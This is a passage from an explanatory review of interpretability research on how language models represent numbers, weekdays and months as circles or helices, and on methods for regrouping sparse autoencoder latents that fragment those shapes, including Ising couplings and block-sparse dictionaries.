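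Their main intervention used a linear probe instead of the SAE. They trained the probe to map the starting day's vector to a circle, moved the vector to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector with the other day's.

They then repeated the intervention in the plane they had found from the SAE cluster in layer 8 of Mistral. The table shows the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new answer, so lower values mean a stronger effect.

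| How they found the circle | Applied to layer 8 | Applied to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Plane from the SAE cluster in layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The SAE plane was slightly less effective than the ordinary probe in its own layer, but it still worked two layers earlier, where the probe failed. This is good evidence that regrouped latents can reveal something the model uses. However, the researchers still needed the names of the days to find each day's position in the plane.

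Positions between the days also have meaning. In Mistral, the vector for "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday. When the researchers tried points at many angles and distances from the centre, the angle largely determined the model's answer.

These results don't show that the models add by rotating the circle, because moving the starting month around its circle changes the input to the calculation, whatever method the model uses afterwards. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8 and adds ordinary numbers.

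### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the similarity of decoder directions is a poor guide to which latents belong together. Two latents that span a circle's plane can be perpendicular, and if ten latents tile the circle of last digits, those for 2 and 7 point in opposite directions.

Latents that tile a circle may also rarely be active together. With one latent per last digit, every number activates exactly one of the ten, so a search for latents that are often active together misses the group. A search could instead look for latents that are active together less often than chance would predict.

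Ordinary correlation is close to zero for two digit latents, even though they are never active together. If each were active on 0.5% of tokens, two independent latents would be active together about 25 times in a million tokens, while two digit latents would never be. The correlation between the digit latents would still be only −0.005, because both are inactive on nearly all tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability:

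p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ), with the first sum over all pairs of latents

The state sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The value hᵢ accounts for how often the latent is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relation between two latents once the model has accounted for the others. With only two latents, the coupling would be

J = ¼ · log [P(both active)·P(neither active) / (P(only i active)·P(only j active))]

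If the two latents are never active together, the coupling J between them falls towards minus infinity unless large couplings are penalized. The digit latents therefore get a strong negative coupling even though their correlation is tiny.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Record which latents are active on each input, ignoring the strength of their activations.
2. Fit h and J by predicting each latent's state from the states of all the others. This avoids a sum over every possible pattern.
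3. Ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard network algorithm to find groups of strongly coupled latents.
4. Keep a group only if a few principal components describe its activations well, as they should for a low-dimensional shape.

The signs of the couplings then indicate how the group represents the shape. Bhalla and colleagues average these signs over all pairs to get a score from −1 to 1. Latents that jointly span the whole shape score near 1, and ten latents that each fire on only one digit, all different, score −1. In a diluted representation, positive and negative signs roughly cancel. For example, if 20 latents each cover three consecutive digits, with two latents starting at each digit, 90 pairs overlap and 100 don't. If the overlapping pairs have positive couplings and the rest have negative ones, the score is −0.05.

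However, mutual exclusion alone can't identify a circle, because unrelated latents, such as one for numbers ending in 7 and one for the word "Monday", may also never be active on the same token. Fitting the model only to number tokens would remove such cases, but the model might then split the helix into parts, separating the last digit from the size because the two vary almost independently.

### Results on artificial data and on Llama

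In tests on sums of 48 artificial shapes, including circles and helices, the couplings matched the true groups most clearly when 8 to 16 latents were active at a time. Vectors rebuilt from the recovered groups had the right form for all eight types of shape.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues used labelled examples to select nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, and compared five measures on them. Ising couplings clearly separated the three concepts, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active when another is. Decoder similarity and activation correlation failed to separate them. The simpler measure's success suggests that latents for the same concept were often active together, since its values would be near zero for mutually exclusive latents. The test therefore provides little evidence about ten mutually exclusive digits, where the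 Ising model should be most useful.

Nine latents are also too few to show that decoder similarity fails in general. Engels and colleagues had used it to find the days of the week in two other models.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the procedure without labels on an SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The temperature group involves numbers, but its vectors lie roughly along a line. The reported groups don't include a circle or helix of integers.

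Evidence from outside the group is less encouraging. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* mentions little success with Ising-style couplings and correlations on SAEs for vision models. It also tests two other ways of regrouping latents on 128 artificial features, half lines and half curved shapes. The table gives the average share of each feature's variance that the best-matching unit or group recovered.

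| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping helped in every case, but less when features tended to occur together, because the grouping methods can wrongly merge two such features into one. The second column is probably closer to real text, where numbers often appear with particular units, dates or currencies.

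### Dictionaries made of planes and subspaces

The block-sparse dictionary in the last row needs no regrouping in principle. Fel and colleagues designed it to rebuild a vector as

x ≈ Σ z_g·D_g, with the sum over a few active blocks g

D_g contains a small set of directions, three in the test above, and z_g contains the position along each, which can be negative. Only the length of z_g determines whether a block is active. On a circle of radius 1, this length is 1 at every angle, so one block can cover the circle without the incentive to add more that an L1 penalty creates for single latents.

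Even so, in ten training runs on the artificial features, some shapes were often split between two blocks that described nearly perpendicular parts of them, although a single block nearly always recovered a helix. When eight blocks were active on data with four features per point, every feature split. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. The real models that Fel and colleagues studied process or generate images, so the results don't show how such a dictionary would represent integers.

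Dalili and Mahdavi tested a similar design on language models. Their dictionary limits the number of active groups and uses a penalty to reduce the number of dimensions each group uses. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they compared 77 ordinary latents with 8 groups, all of which respond to month names. The 12 most important latents accounted for 28% of the total activation, while the two most important groups accounted for 67% of the total length of the group vectors. In one group, the months' average vectors formed a complete ring in calendar order.

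The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a group has several dimensions and a latent has one. The ring is better evidence, since the researchers could see it without first assembling a set of latents. In comparisons on GPT-2 with equal budgets, the larger units predicted the members of concept families more accurately from a few coordinates but reconstructed the model's vectors less well.

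### Is fragmentation a fault?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that dividing a shape among latents hides the variable that the model computes with. Someone who inspects one latent at a time sees only a small part of the shape and may give that latent a misleading label. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that the division explains why steering (changing a model's output by adding to its vectors) often fails with single latents. Increasing one latent can push a vector off the manifold instead of along it.

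The circle of last digits shows how this could happen. If a vector is at 7 and a researcher adds the direction for 8 with an activation of 1, the result is halfway between the two digits, at 1.9 times the normal distance from the centre. Getting within 5 degrees of 8 takes an activation of 5.9, which puts the vector at 6.7 times the normal distance. Adding the direction for 8 with an activation of 1 and subtracting the direction for 7 gives exactly the right point. Gould and colleagues exchanged digit features in Pythia in this way, often successfully. Local latents can therefore steer a model if the researcher knows which ones to exchange.

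It is less clear how much harm leaving the circle does. Mistral's answers about weekdays depended mainly on the angle, even when Engels and colleagues doubled the radius. Feucht and colleagues had to make Llama's circles ten times larger before their intervention worked. Bhalla and colleagues changed Llama's outputs smoothly by moving vectors along several curves. This shows that the curves matter, but it doesn't show that distance from them explains why single latents fail.

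Part of the case for local latents is that an SAE with accurate reconstructions must preserve the geometry, which Bhalla and colleagues accept. The latents are then a valid description of the same vectors, divided up in another way. Neuroscientists describe place cells in the hippocampus similarly. Each cell is active when the animal is in one small area, and together the cells represent the animal's location.

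Local latents can also be easier to interpret. Anyone can check against examples whether a latent is active on numbers ending in 7, whereas the cosine coordinate of the period-10 circle has the same value for 3 and 7. Gurnee and colleagues needed latents to discover how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, even though the curve later gave a simpler explanation.

The results of regrouping also depend on choices such as the similarity threshold, the number of clusters, and how researchers plot each group. Bhalla and colleagues saw the shapes most clearly when they projected the model's original vectors onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions. Because this plot uses the original vectors, it can show a circle that the latents' activations preserve poorly.

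Fragmentation is therefore a greater problem for explaining a computation than for describing what a vector contains.

### What a list of latents misses about addition

A complete list of latents could describe the addition of last digits as a table with a hundred entries, one for each pair of digits, such as 6 and 9. The list would correctly predict the last digit of any sum and show the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

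If the model uses the Clock algorithm, all hundred entries in the table follow from one rule, but the table doesn't show it. Adding one to either number rotates the sum by 36 degrees on the circle of period 10, whatever the other number is. The list also doesn't show how the neurons' waves combine to reinforce the useful parts and cancel the unwanted ones.

Some errors also look arbitrary in a list of last digits. Feucht and colleagues caused Llama to give answers with the wrong parity. A period-2 component explains these errors directly, but the list spreads that component over all ten latents. When the researchers transferred the sum 14, 114 also became more likely. The circles explain this too, whereas a list would give 14 and 114 different latents for size.

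Regrouping latents into a circle doesn't prove that the model adds angles, because ten digits can lie on a circle even if the model looks up their sums in a table. One way to distinguish the two methods is to have the model add 1 to a vector halfway between 7 and 8. Adding angles should give similar support to 8 and 9, whereas a table with sharp boundaries between the digits should favour one of them.
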